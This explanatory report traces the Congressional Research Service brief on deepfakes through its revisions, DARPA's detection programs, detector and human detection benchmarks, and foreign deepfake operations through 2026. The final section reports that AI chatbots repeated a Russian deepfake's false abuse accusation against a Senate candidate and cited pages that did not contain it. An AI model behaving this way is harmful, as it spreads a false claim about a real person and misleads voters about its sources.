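# The Congressional Research Service Brief "Deep Fakes and National Security"

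## What the brief said in 2019 and how it was revised to 2023

*Deep Fakes and National Security* is a two-page Congressional Research Service brief that introduces members of the US Congress to deepfakes, which are realistic photos, audio recordings, videos and other forgeries made with artificial intelligence (AI). Kelley Sayler and Laurie Harris wrote the brief, which first appeared on 14 October 2019. The latest known version is dated 17 April 2023. The brief mainly covers how well people and software can detect deepfakes, how foreign governments might use them against the United States, and what Congress could do about them.

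The Congressional Research Service (CRS), founded in 1914, is the part of the Library of Congress that does research for committees and members of both parties in both chambers. In a job notice in the Tribal College Journal, *Library of Congress, Congressional Research Service*, CRS describes its analysis as "authoritative, confidential, objective, and nonpartisan". Its publications range from long reports to short legal notes. The deepfake brief, IF11333, is part of In Focus, its series of two-page briefs.

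Sayler is CRS's analyst in advanced technology and global security, and most of her other briefs are about weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, lasers and autonomous systems. Before that she was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's page *Kelley Sayler* lists articles on drones and on whether the B-21 bomber needs a pilot. Harris is an analyst in science and technology policy who writes on AI and its regulation.

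Sayler and Harris make no recommendations. Each version of the brief carries a notice that CRS serves as "nonpartisan shared staff" and works only under the direction of Congress. Members of both parties have to be able to use its work, and CRS has long set out the arguments on a question and left the choice to them. The brief therefore ends with seven questions, some of which include "if any" or "if at all" so that doing nothing remains a possible answer.

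### The text of October 2019

Sayler and Harris begin with the word itself, which they date to 2017, and with three parts of Congress's work that deepfakes could affect: oversight, the defense budget and the regulation of social media. They then explain how a deepfake comes about, and here they rely on one technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A GAN consists of two such networks, and training goes through the same cycle again and again:

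1. The first network, the generator, turns random numbers into a counterfeit, for instance a picture of a face.
2. The second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of counterfeits and real pictures and gives each one a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real.
3. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that real pictures score higher and counterfeits lower.
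4. The program then adjusts the generator the other way, so that its next counterfeits score higher.

In the standard design, the generator has no direct access to the real pictures. It learns about faces only through the discriminator's scores, so a better discriminator makes for a better generator. Sayler and Harris write that the cycle often runs thousands or millions of times, until the discriminator can no longer tell real data from counterfeit. In theory, the discriminator then returns 0.5 for everything, but engineers usually stop well before that point, and the output keeps small faults. The brief's only illustration is a GAN-made portrait of a woman whose earrings do not match.

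Sayler and Harris acknowledged that media manipulation was not new, but the combination of realism, speed and low cost worried them. Training a neural network takes powerful processors, which few individuals own but anyone can rent from a cloud computing company. The software was free, and photographs and recordings of public figures were widely available online. People far outside intelligence services could therefore make convincing forgeries, even without skill, a laboratory or a large budget. Four years later, US security agencies described this as normal. The Department of Defense's *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), a joint information sheet, calls the market "flooded with free, easily accessible tools" and their use "essentially plug-and-play".

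Before discussing the threats, Sayler and Harris describe harmless examples of deep fakes: videos by internet users that put the actor Nicolas Cage into films he never made, a museum's interactive Salvador Dalí, and synthetic medical images that help train software to recognize rare diseases without exposing patients' records.

The first is election interference. A hostile state or a political operative could release a fake video of a candidate saying something inflammatory. Sayler and Harris suggest that forged audio or video could strengthen an effort like Russia's influence campaign during the 2016 presidential election. The second is blackmail of elected officials or people with access to classified information. The third is espionage. Foreign intelligence operatives had already used deepfake photos to create fake social media accounts, through which they had tried to recruit sources.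 A fourth possibility, which Sayler and Harris attribute to "some analysts", is fake atrocity footage, such as a video appearing to show US troops committing war crimes, made to radicalize a population or draw recruits to a terrorist group.

The last threat, which requires no forgery, is what the professors Danielle Keats Citron and Robert Chesney call the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. A politician caught on tape can say that the tape is fake, and the claim is believable only because listeners know that such fakes exist. Citron and Chesney therefore expect the dividend to grow as the technology spreads and more people learn about it. As an example of such doubt in politics, Sayler and Harris cite a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo. His opponents called it a deepfake, and outside experts could not determine whether it was.

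Most of this list was conjecture in 2019, worded as what "could" happen. Sayler and Harris could point to existing cases for only two of the five threats, the fake accounts and the disputed video from Gabon. They presented the 2016 campaign as a precedent for foreign interference but cited no deepfake in it.

Sayler and Harris write that deepfakes can "often be detected without specialized detection tools", but that the technology is fast approaching a point where unaided people will find detection very difficult or impossible. They then describe two programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military. Media Forensics (MediFor) looked for signs of manipulation in photos and videos, and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) was also meant to judge where a fake came from and whether it was malicious. MediFor had $17.5 million in fiscal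 year 2019 and was due to get $5.3 million in fiscal year 2020 as it wound down.

The policy part takes up two short paragraphs. Some analysts expected forgers to update their software whenever a detector found a flaw, so they wanted social media platforms to label or authenticate content as well. Others thought existing law was sufficient and feared that regulation would burden the platforms or unconstitutionally restrict free speech and art. Some experts put their hopes in educating the public and reducing the incentives to make malicious deepfakes. Sayler and Harris do not name any of these people, so a congressional aide reading the brief could not look up their reasoning or judge their standing.

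The brief also doesn't mention a conflict between two parts of its text. If the liar's dividend grows as more people learn about deepfakes, a campaign to teach the public about them could add to it. The campaign might still be worthwhile, since people who have never heard of deepfakes are easier to fool with one, but a member of Congress considering public education would want to know about this risk.

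### What changed between versions

CRS replaces the text of its briefs as events require and numbers each version. Sayler and Harris's revisions include those of 26 August 2020, 7 May 2021, 8 June 2021, 3 June 2022 and 17 April 2023. The June 2022 text is version 5 and the April 2023 text is version 7, so version 6 presumably came out between them, but no copy has been found.

| Version | Date | Main changes | SemaFor funding as stated |
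| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 October 2019 | First text | No figure |
| 2 | 26 August 2020 | First SemaFor figures; MediFor due to finish in FY2021 | $9.7 million in FY2020; $17.6 million expected for FY2021 |
| 3 | 7 May 2021 | Section 589F, a law ordering a Pentagon assessment of deepfakes; MediFor finished, its budget gone from the text | Same as version 2 |
| 4 | 8 June 2021 | New SemaFor figures | $19.7 million in FY2021; $23.4 million requested for FY2022 |
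| 5 | 3 June 2022 | The false surrender video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky; a law on GAN research | $28.9 million requested for FY2023, $7.9 million above FY2022 |
| 7 | 17 April 2023 | New SemaFor figures; Harris's name now first | $18 million requested for FY2024, $4 million under FY2023 |

Some developments reached the brief sooner than others. The Zelensky video circulated in March 2022 and was in the brief by June. The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act, a law on GAN research, passed in the Congress that ended in January 2021, but it is missing from both 2021 versions of the brief.

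No single version of the brief gives SemaFor's budget over time, but figures from different versions can be combined. (The US government's fiscal year, or FY, begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) For some years, Sayler and Harris give only the request and how much it differed from the previous year's appropriation, so the appropriation has to be calculated. The FY2023 request of $28.9 million was $7.9 million more than the FY2022 appropriation, which was therefore $21.0 million. The FY2024 request of $18 million was $4 million less than the FY2023 appropriation, which was therefore $22 million.

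| Fiscal year | Expected or requested | Received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | No figure | $9.7 million |
| 2021 | $17.6 million expected | $19.7 million |
| 2022 | $23.4 million requested | About $21.0 million |
| 2023 | $28.9 million requested | About $22 million |
| 2024 | $18 million requested | No figure |

SemaFor's funding doubled in its second year and then nearly levelled off, totaling about $72 million over four years. In FY2022 the program received about $2 million less than DARPA requested, and in FY2023 about $7 million less. The request for FY2024 was smaller, probably more because the program was ending in September 2024, the last month of that fiscal year, than because DARPA had lost interest.

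### What stayed the same

Sayler and Harris changed little else. In 2021 they replaced "Western sources" with "sources" in the sentence on espionage and corrected a verb in the first of the seven questions. The questions otherwise stayed the same, and the brief kept the portrait with the odd earrings and the misspelling "publically".

Two of the unchanged passages matter more. One is the claim that deepfakes can "often be detected without specialized detection tools". The sentence begins with "today", which meant October 2019 in the first version and April 2023 in the seventh. Sayler and Harris don't cite a test of how well people detect deepfakes in either version. The Zelensky video gave the claim some support in 2022, since experts found the forgery unsophisticated. But one crude fake is weak evidence about the rest, especially since people tend to hear about the fakes that somebody caught.

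The other is the explanation of the technology, which in all six versions presents deepfakes chiefly as the product of GANs. This was already incomplete in 2019, because the face-swapping software that made the word "deepfake" famous in 2017 relied on autoencoders. These networks compress a picture of a face into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. To swap faces, a user trained the software on pictures of two people, then compressed the first person's face and rebuilt it with the part of the network trained on the second.

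By April 2023 the gap was much wider, because most of the leading image generators had moved to diffusion models, and video generators followed. A diffusion model is trained on real pictures mixed with random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to obscure the picture completely. A single network estimates the noise, and training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise actually added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps, until an image is left. A written description guides each step.

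A diffusion model has no discriminator to compete against. It generates images more slowly than a GAN, which produces a picture in one pass, but its training is more stable and works better on huge, mixed collections of images. One model can therefore draw almost anything a user can describe, whereas a typical GAN of 2019 could draw only the kind of thing in its training set, such as faces. In their argument about cheap tools, Sayler and Harris had imagined an unskilled operator who downloads software and gathers data on the target. Diffusion models made this problem worse, because Stable Diffusion, a free image generator released in August 2022, needed only a typed sentence for many purposes. It had been public for nearly eight months when version 7 of the brief appeared.

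The omission does limited damage to the brief as a whole. Sayler and Harris define deepfakes as realistic forgeries made with AI, "especially" GANs, which leaves room for other methods. None of the threats depends on which kind of network made the picture. The omission does hurt readers who wanted to understand detection, because the brief's only concrete example of a telltale fault comes from a technique that was already going out of use.

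### CRS on deepfakes after April 2023

The seventh version is the latest known, and CRS seems to have stopped directing readers to the brief. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a selected list of its publications on AI, omits the brief from both its April and 20 November 2026 editions. Because the list is selective, the omission does not prove that CRS has withdrawn the brief. Age alone does not explain the omission either, since the November edition includes three In Focus briefs by Sayler with lower numbers than IF11333. The brief is also not among the five readings on AI in the Congressional Research Service's *Science and Technology Issues for the 119th Congress* (2026), for which Harris is the contact.

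In February 2024, *Emerging Military Technologies* (Sayler, 2024) condensed the brief into one paragraph of a long report. That paragraph lists false news reports, damage to public trust and the blackmail of officials as threats, now as tools of "gray zone" conflict, meaning hostile acts short of declared war. Its arguments about labeling and free speech repeat those of 2019 nearly word for word. Sayler's two-page survey of the same field that November, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), has a section on AI but doesn't mention deepfakes.

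Other Congressional Research Service analysts wrote about the legal questions, treating each kind of harm separately. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023) covers AI-generated campaign advertisements and whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech would allow Congress to regulate them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) reported that no federal statute or regulation specifically addressed AI in political campaigns. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains a law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, which the law calls "digital forgeries". The list of November 2026 also includes a legal note and a video on the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their own face or voice.

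These later publications treat deepfakes mainly as a wrong done to voters, candidates or the people depicted. The November 2026 list has a defense and national security category, with 12 entries on subjects such as autonomous weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and Chinese AI models in federal agencies. None of the 12 has deepfakes in its title.

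## DARPA's detection programs and how well detection works, 2016 to 2026

MediFor, the older of the two DARPA programs in the brief, ran from 2016 to 2020 and dealt with single images and videos. At that time, an analyst who doubted a picture had only scattered forensic tools, each suited to part of the problem. DARPA wanted one platform that would automatically find manipulations, explain how they were made and help people decide whether to use the image, according to its program page, *MediFor*.

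### MediFor's three tests

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) divides the checks into three kinds. Matt Turek, a co-author, managed DARPA's follow-on program in its early years.

- Digital integrity concerns traces in the pixels and the file. The pixels of a camera's sensor differ slightly in their response to light, which leaves a faint pattern in every photo. If a forger pastes in a face from another camera, the pattern breaks at the edge of the face.
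- Physical integrity concerns the laws of physics. Two people standing side by side in sunlight should cast shadows in the same direction, and a ball in a video should not speed up in midair.
- Semantic integrity concerns agreement with other sources. A photo that supposedly shows a city on a certain afternoon is suspect if it shows heavy rain and the weather records report a clear sky.

Pixel traces are the easiest of these to lose, because a website can erase them by recompressing the photo. Shadows and weather survive copying, but they only help if the scene has shadows or the analyst knows the supposed time and place. Only the semantic test can catch a genuine photo with a false caption.

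The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested MediFor's detectors every year from 2017 to 2020. A detector gives each item a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an item counts as fake. The detection rate is the share of fakes above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine items above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so NIST also used a measure that needs no threshold, the AUROC, which is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. The AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

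In the 2018 round, seventeen teams ran detectors on 3,265 manipulated and 14,156 genuine images, and four teams tried a smaller set of videos (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020, *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)*). *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2020) gives the results of the last round.

| Year | Material | Best AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
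| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Images | 83% | 47% |
| 2018 | Video | 59% | 12–13% |
| 2020 | Images | 81% | About 44% |
| 2020 | Video | 92% | 27% |
| 2020 | Video with metadata | 99% | 94% |

Image detection scores didn't improve, but NIST built a new test set each year, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Video detection clearly did improve. The 94% comes from detectors that could also read the metadata, the information a camera or editing program writes into a file. Analysts have that information when they receive the original file, but often not when they find the video on social media. In a side study, Fiscus and colleagues found that video detectors did worst on clips processed to imitate an Instagram upload.

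Most of the test material was ordinary edits, such as pasting, cloning and cropping, so the table is limited evidence of how well detectors find deepfakes. The 2018 round did include a separate challenge on GAN-made images, in which the best AUROC was 79%. Lee and colleagues advise caution with that figure because the fakes also contained other edits, which a detector could have picked up instead.

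In 2020, the leading image detector achieved an AUROC of 81% on unfamiliar images from NIST, although its developers had measured above 99% on their own images.

### SemaFor and the "violent group"

SemaFor started in 2020. DARPA reasoned in *SemaFor* that forgers could fool statistical checks with a little extra effort, but that generators kept making semantic mistakes. One example is a GAN-made face with mismatched earrings, like the one in the brief's illustration. A forger has to get every detail right because a defender needs only one error to detect the fake.

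In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a slide presentation for prospective contractors, Turek (2019) explained the program's three tasks with an invented news story. The story, credited to Bob Smith of "NewsWire", reports that a "vast, violent group" gathered in the rain at the US Capitol to protest cuts in Social Security. It comes with pictures and a recording in which a speaker thanks a cheering crowd for coming out on a beautiful spring day.

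Detection means deciding whether somebody has falsified the material. In Turek's example, the pictures and sound fit the word "protest" but do not support "violent group". Attribution means checking whether the story comes from its supposed source. Smith normally covers technology, the vocabulary suggests a different writer, and NewsWire uses images differently. Characterization means judging intent. The system classifies the story as malicious because of the many mismatches, the unsupported word "violent" and the false use of a credible organization's name.

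Every pixel in this story could be genuine, so a MediFor-style check would find nothing. Looking for mismatches has a weakness too, because real journalism also contains them. A careless reporter can call a peaceful crowd violent, and a speaker can call a rainy day beautiful. Software adds more mismatches when it transcribes a word or identifies a picture incorrectly, and Turek asked bidders to explain how they would deal with that.

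No single algorithm was supposed to settle the matter. DARPA (2021) announced that teams led by Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley would write the algorithms, and that Lockheed Martin would build a prototype to bring them together. The planned process went roughly like this:

1. Each algorithm gives an item a score and the evidence for it.
2. The teams calibrate their scores, so that 0.8 from one detector means the same as 0.8 from another.
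3. The prototype merges the scores into one for detection, one for attribution and one for characterization, and combines the evidence into a single explanation.
4. It ranks the items, so that an analyst can begin with those most in need of review. An intelligence analyst and a police officer could get different rankings.

Turek let the bidders choose the method of merging. The ranking matters because most synthetic media is harmless, and a long list of correctly identified jokes and advertisements does little to help an analyst.

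### The targets, and what they would mean for an analyst

Turek set targets for three phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. For comparison, he said people detect 60% of deepfakes, though he gave no false alarm rate, and existing image software detects 80% with 10% false alarms. The first target was therefore no improvement on existing software for images alone. The difficulty was reaching it on news stories that mix text, pictures and sound, and later on social media posts, technical propaganda and whole collections of articles.

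The usefulness of such rates depends on what share of clips are fake. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 clips and 10,000 of them (1%) are fake.

| Phase | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Fakes caught | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flagged clips that are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8,000 | 99,000 | 7% |
| 2 | 85% | 8% | 8,500 | 79,200 | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

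The last column gives the share of fakes among the flagged clips, pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of fakes among all clips, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Genuine clips outnumber fakes 99 to 1, so the 5% of genuine clips flagged by mistake far outnumber the 90% of fakes that are caught.

At the final target, about 85% of flagged clips would be genuine. Reviewing all 58,500 at one minute each would take one analyst 975 hours, or about 24 working weeks. An agency could not reasonably delete a video or accuse a foreign government because of a flag alone. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

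Flagging still cuts the number of clips to review by 94% while catching nine out of ten fakes. Combining detectors could help further, since a second check with the same rates and independent errors would raise the share of fakes among flagged clips from 15% to 77%. Independence is hard to get, however, because detectors trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Flags are also much more reliable when the clips are already suspicious. If half of them are fake, about 95% of the flags are correct. A system that met the final target would therefore suit an analyst checking doubtful clips far better than a platform scanning everything.

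No public scores against SemaFor's targets have surfaced, so it is not known whether the program met them. The closest available substitute is *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, a paper that draws on the program and reports results across 111 evaluation tasks. DARPA paid for regular, large evaluations, so the scores presumably exist, but Congress can't easily judge what the money bought while they remain unpublished.

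Christodorescu and colleagues describe one impressive experiment, in which the chip company NVIDIA held back a new image generator, StyleGAN3, while SemaFor's researchers tried to detect its output without seeing any examples or knowing its design. Their detectors reached an AUROC above 99%, and NVIDIA released them on the same day as the generator. The usual worry about such results, that the detectors were trained on the generator's output, doesn't apply here. But StyleGAN3 was a fairly mild test of detecting an unfamiliar generator, because it was another GAN from a company whose earlier GANs were already public. The diffusion models that soon replaced GANs were a bigger change.

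Other software from the two programs avoids this problem by modeling the person rather than the generator. From about an hour of genuine video, it learns how a particular politician moves their head and face when speaking, so it can tell the real person from an impersonator or a deepfake. This suits the brief's scenario of a forged video of a candidate, but it doesn't work for people without an hour of footage or for fake scenes that show no one famous.

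### What followed SemaFor

DARPA began handing over the results before SemaFor ended. *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024) claims "hundreds of analytics and methods" from the two programs and announces two ways of sharing them. One was a catalog of open-source tools for researchers and companies. The other was AI FORCE, a series of public contests to build software that separates fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, including those edited by ordinary means. AI FORCE was much narrower than SemaFor because it did not cover sound, text, or questions of source and intent.

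In March 2025, about six months after SemaFor ended, DARPA signed a research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes (DARPA, *Furthering deepfake defenses*, 2025). The institute took over AI FORCE, including announcing results and awarding research grants at academic conferences.

Later in 2025, DARPA hired Aptima to turn the research into commercial products. According to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, Aptima is to find markets, build working prototypes and seek customers. The article describes possible uses in newsrooms, election offices and social media companies but names no buyer. Aptima does not appear to have announced a finished product by December 2026.

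### How detectors fare against newer fakes

The public tests since 2024 cover published detectors and some commercial ones, but none covers SemaFor's full system. The two from 2026 also remove the sound and give the software no news story or source to check. They therefore provide little evidence about SemaFor's semantic approach, but a good deal about the software available to a newsroom or a congressional office.

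*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on videos, audio recordings and images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, on social media or through the checking service TrueMedia.org. Nine open-source detectors had AUROCs of 87% to 100% on the datasets their developers had used, but 43% to 63% on this material. The best commercial products did better, correctly classifying 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of recordings. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. However, the collection is harder than average, since people tend to submit what they can't work out themselves.

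In August 2026, Liang, Ma and colleagues presented a test called RA-Bench in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and similar events and gave the first frame of each, with a written description, to nine video generators. This imitates a forger who starts from a genuine news photo. Seven detectors then scored the real clips and 16,056 generated ones. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real clips, the detectors caught on average between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught 5% of the fakes. A detector that caught 7.5% would find 750 fakes in the million clips above and wrongly flag 49,500 genuine clips.

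Liang and colleagues also tested video-capable AI models that other researchers had trained to spot fakes. These models caught 46.0% of the generated clips on average, but only 1.4% after the clips went through a simulation of social media sharing.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026) helps explain the failures. It tested nine detectors on 271 real clips of one person speaking, for instance at a podium or in a studio, and 2,420 imitations from seven recent generators. The detectors had AUROCs of 44.0% to 69.7%, compared with 75.6% to 94.3% on a collection of face swaps and animated faces. All nine were trained on a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces. Newer generators create the whole scene, so there may be no seam around the face to detect.

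Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo. Its AUROC rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, including Google's Veo 3.1, so newer fakes contain traces that software can learn to detect. But the retrained detector did no better than before on another commercial generator, Kling 3.0. Retraining on a different generator's clips lowered the detector's average score, so it was hard to predict which training clips would help.

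The outcome resembles the "cat-and-mouse game" that some analysts in the brief feared, but deliberate evasion doesn't seem to be the cause. Detectors fell behind while the companies behind Veo and Kling were presumably trying to make better video. A forger trying to evade detection would start with that advantage. This strengthens the 2019 argument for labeling authentic content as well as detecting fakes.

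### How well people do

The brief also forecast that people would soon find it very difficult or impossible to detect deepfakes unaided. Shykula and colleagues tested this with about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who watched muted five-second clips and judged each real or fake. The volunteers identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections made mostly with older techniques.

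The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper calls near chance. That slightly understates their ability. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, and guessing at that rate would have caught only 24% of the fakes. Still, their ability would not help much in practice. On the million clips above, people with these rates would catch 5,260 fakes and wrongly suspect 237,600 genuine clips.

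For some generators, it is already "impossible" for people to tell fake clips from real ones. The volunteers flagged 25.2% of the clips that the free generator LTX 2.3 made from a frame of real video, almost the same rate at which they flagged genuine clips. At the other end of the range, they caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine. Human reviewers' success also varied by generator in RA-Bench, where they recognized only 40.7% of the clips from Seedance 2.0. "Very difficult" is therefore a fair description of the average in 2026, at least for short, silent clips. Longer clips with sound would give people more clues, but viewers outside a study are not told to look for fakes.

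People with time and tools do better. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts are at least 90% accurate when they can search for the original footage and check the source. They based this on how often their own labelers agreed with each other, and two people can agree on a wrong answer. The estimate still suggests that tracing a clip's origin is often a better use of effort than examining the clip more closely.

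Software and people also make different mistakes. Three of the nine detectors had AUROCs of about 80% to 84% on the LTX clips that the volunteers could not tell from real footage. But most of the nine did worse than chance on the Grok clips, which people found easiest.

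## Deepfakes in foreign influence operations, 2019 to 2026

Poor detection matters most if foreign governments can do real damage with deepfakes. The public evidence on whether they can comes from a handful of cases, and nobody has established who was responsible for several of them.

### Gabon and Ukraine

The earliest case probably didn't involve a deepfake. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view for weeks, while his government said little about his health. At New Year his office released a video address in which he rarely blinked and his face moved stiffly. A political opponent called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station in a coup attempt that loyal forces ended within hours.

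Forensic analysts who tested the recording for the Washington Post in 2020 found no sign of manipulation, and a stroke could explain the odd movements. The recording did harm, but it is less clear how much of that harm came from the suspicion that it was a deepfake. The Congressional Research Service brief says that Bongo's opponents later cited the video to help justify the coup attempt. In their radio statement, the soldiers complained that the address had deepened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. A genuine video of a sick man could deepen those doubts even if no one suspected a forgery.

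On 16 March 2022, hackers placed a deepfake video of Zelensky on the website of a Ukrainian television channel, and it spread on Facebook, Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. The video showed a stiff Zelensky, with a head that poorly matched his body, telling soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might come, and Zelensky recorded a denial the day it appeared. Russia had an obvious motive, but nobody has publicly established who made the video. There is no record of a Ukrainian unit surrendering because of it.

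Deepfakes may also have led some people to doubt real footage of the war in Ukraine. John Twomey and colleagues at University College Cork studied 1,231 tweets about deepfakes in the war and reported in 2023 that some users were dismissing genuine footage as fake. The team selected only tweets that mentioned deepfakes, so the study can't show how common this was.

### Impersonating officials

In September 2024, Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller pressed him about the coming US election and about firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin found the questions out of character, ended the call and alerted the authorities. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the case in The Cipher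 Brief's *Lawmakers 'Bullseye and Bait' in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* (2025). She writes that unnamed people briefed on the FBI's investigation suggested that the Russian government could be behind the call and that the caller wanted statements to use as propaganda. The FBI does not appear to have published a finding.

In June 2025, an unknown person used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style and contacted officials through the messaging app Signal. News reports on the State Department cable that revealed the impersonation describe at least five targets in all: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, and US officials said the attempts had failed. Siskind's statement that the recordings "deceived at least five government officials and three foreign ministers" therefore seems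 overstated.

Both cases resemble the espionage that "Deep Fakes and National Security" warns about, in which intelligence operatives use fake photos on social media accounts to slowly win a source's trust. An impostor who sounds like a colleague can skip that step and only has to fool one person. Cardin avoided the deception without detection software, by doubting the request and checking through another channel. The known cases are probably skewed toward failures, since an official who falls for a good imitation may never find out.

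Impersonators could make such calls more convincing by using psychological profiles of their targets. Siskind cites Vanderbilt University researchers who found that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, had used AI to build profiles of this kind on people including 117 members of Congress. GoLaxy denies planning to use its tools against US leaders.

The brief also lists deepfake blackmail and fake footage of US troops committing war crimes as threats, but none of the well-documented cases involves either. The lack of well-documented blackmail cases is weak evidence that none have occurred, because a victim who gives in has every reason to keep quiet.

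### Storm-1516 and the 2024 election

Many people expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). In September 2024, however, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called AI an accelerant of foreign influence but not yet a revolutionary tool, and named Russia as the country producing the most AI content about the election. After the vote, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections, a figure that excludes anything they did not review.

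The Russian operation that matters most here is Storm-1516, a name Microsoft gave it. The activist outlet YAC News collects government and academic findings about it in *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference, counted 77 of its operations between August 2023 and March 2025, about 20 of them aimed at elections in Europe and the United States. They followed a common route:

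1. A throwaway account, or a paid stranger posing as a witness, posts the fake.
2. Websites made to look like news outlets republish it as a report.
3. Russian state media, embassies and other Russian networks pass it on to a wider audience.

In December 2024, the US Treasury found that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites. Britain sanctioned the think tank a year later for coordinating support for the influence operation Storm-1516. This is good evidence that the Russian state backed the operation, but individual videos still have to be linked to it separately.

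In October 2024, Storm-1516 circulated a video of a man posing as a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and accusing him of abuse. The real former student said he was not the man in the video, and US intelligence officials publicly blamed Russia within about a week. Storm-1516 does not depend on AI. According to YAC News, researchers at Clemson University found that it had repeatedly hired West African migrants in St Petersburg as actors.

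### The Talarico video

The operation used nearly the same story two years later. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted two videos of a man calling himself Zyon Lewis. He said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him in 2012 at the San Antonio middle school where Talarico taught. The videos had more than 850,000 views within a day, according to the threat intelligence company Alethea, cited in YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

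The fact-checking site Lead Stories exposed the fake largely by telephone. Talarico did have a student named Zyon Lewis, and *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that the site reached him on 21 October. Lewis said he was not the man in the videos, that Talarico had never abused him, and that somebody had probably taken pictures from his Facebook page. He called the result "very bad AI". A commercial detector rated the two videos 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated, and the lips did not quite match the sound. Lewis's denial was stronger evidence than the detector's ratings, because detectors do poorly on newer fakes.

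The attribution is fairly firm but comes from private researchers. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, concluded "with high confidence" on 21 October that Storm-1516 had made the videos. Darren Linvill of Clemson called the link likely because accounts sharing the new videos had also shared Storm-1516's earlier ones, according to the Associated Press report *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). The Russian embassy did not immediately comment, and it has denied interfering in earlier US elections.

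X removed the original posts and suspended the account, but a week later copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares. By election day on 3 November the videos had more than 1.3 million views, according to a partisan newsletter (Shalev 2026, *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we'll fund out if it worked*). Storm-1516 also faked local news broadcasts about two other Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Troy Jackson in Maine. Hany Farid, a specialist in deepfakes, called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake".

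Voters could then also encounter the accusation through chatbots. Jessica Brandt, who once directed ODNI's center on foreign influence, describes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Almost 24 hours after the videos appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

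Brandt's explanation is the "data void", a period when people are asking about a new claim but reliable sources have not yet covered it. A chatbot that searches the web during that period may find little except the fake and its copies. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Brennan Center tests that fit this account. Popular chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, which have been widely rebutted, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

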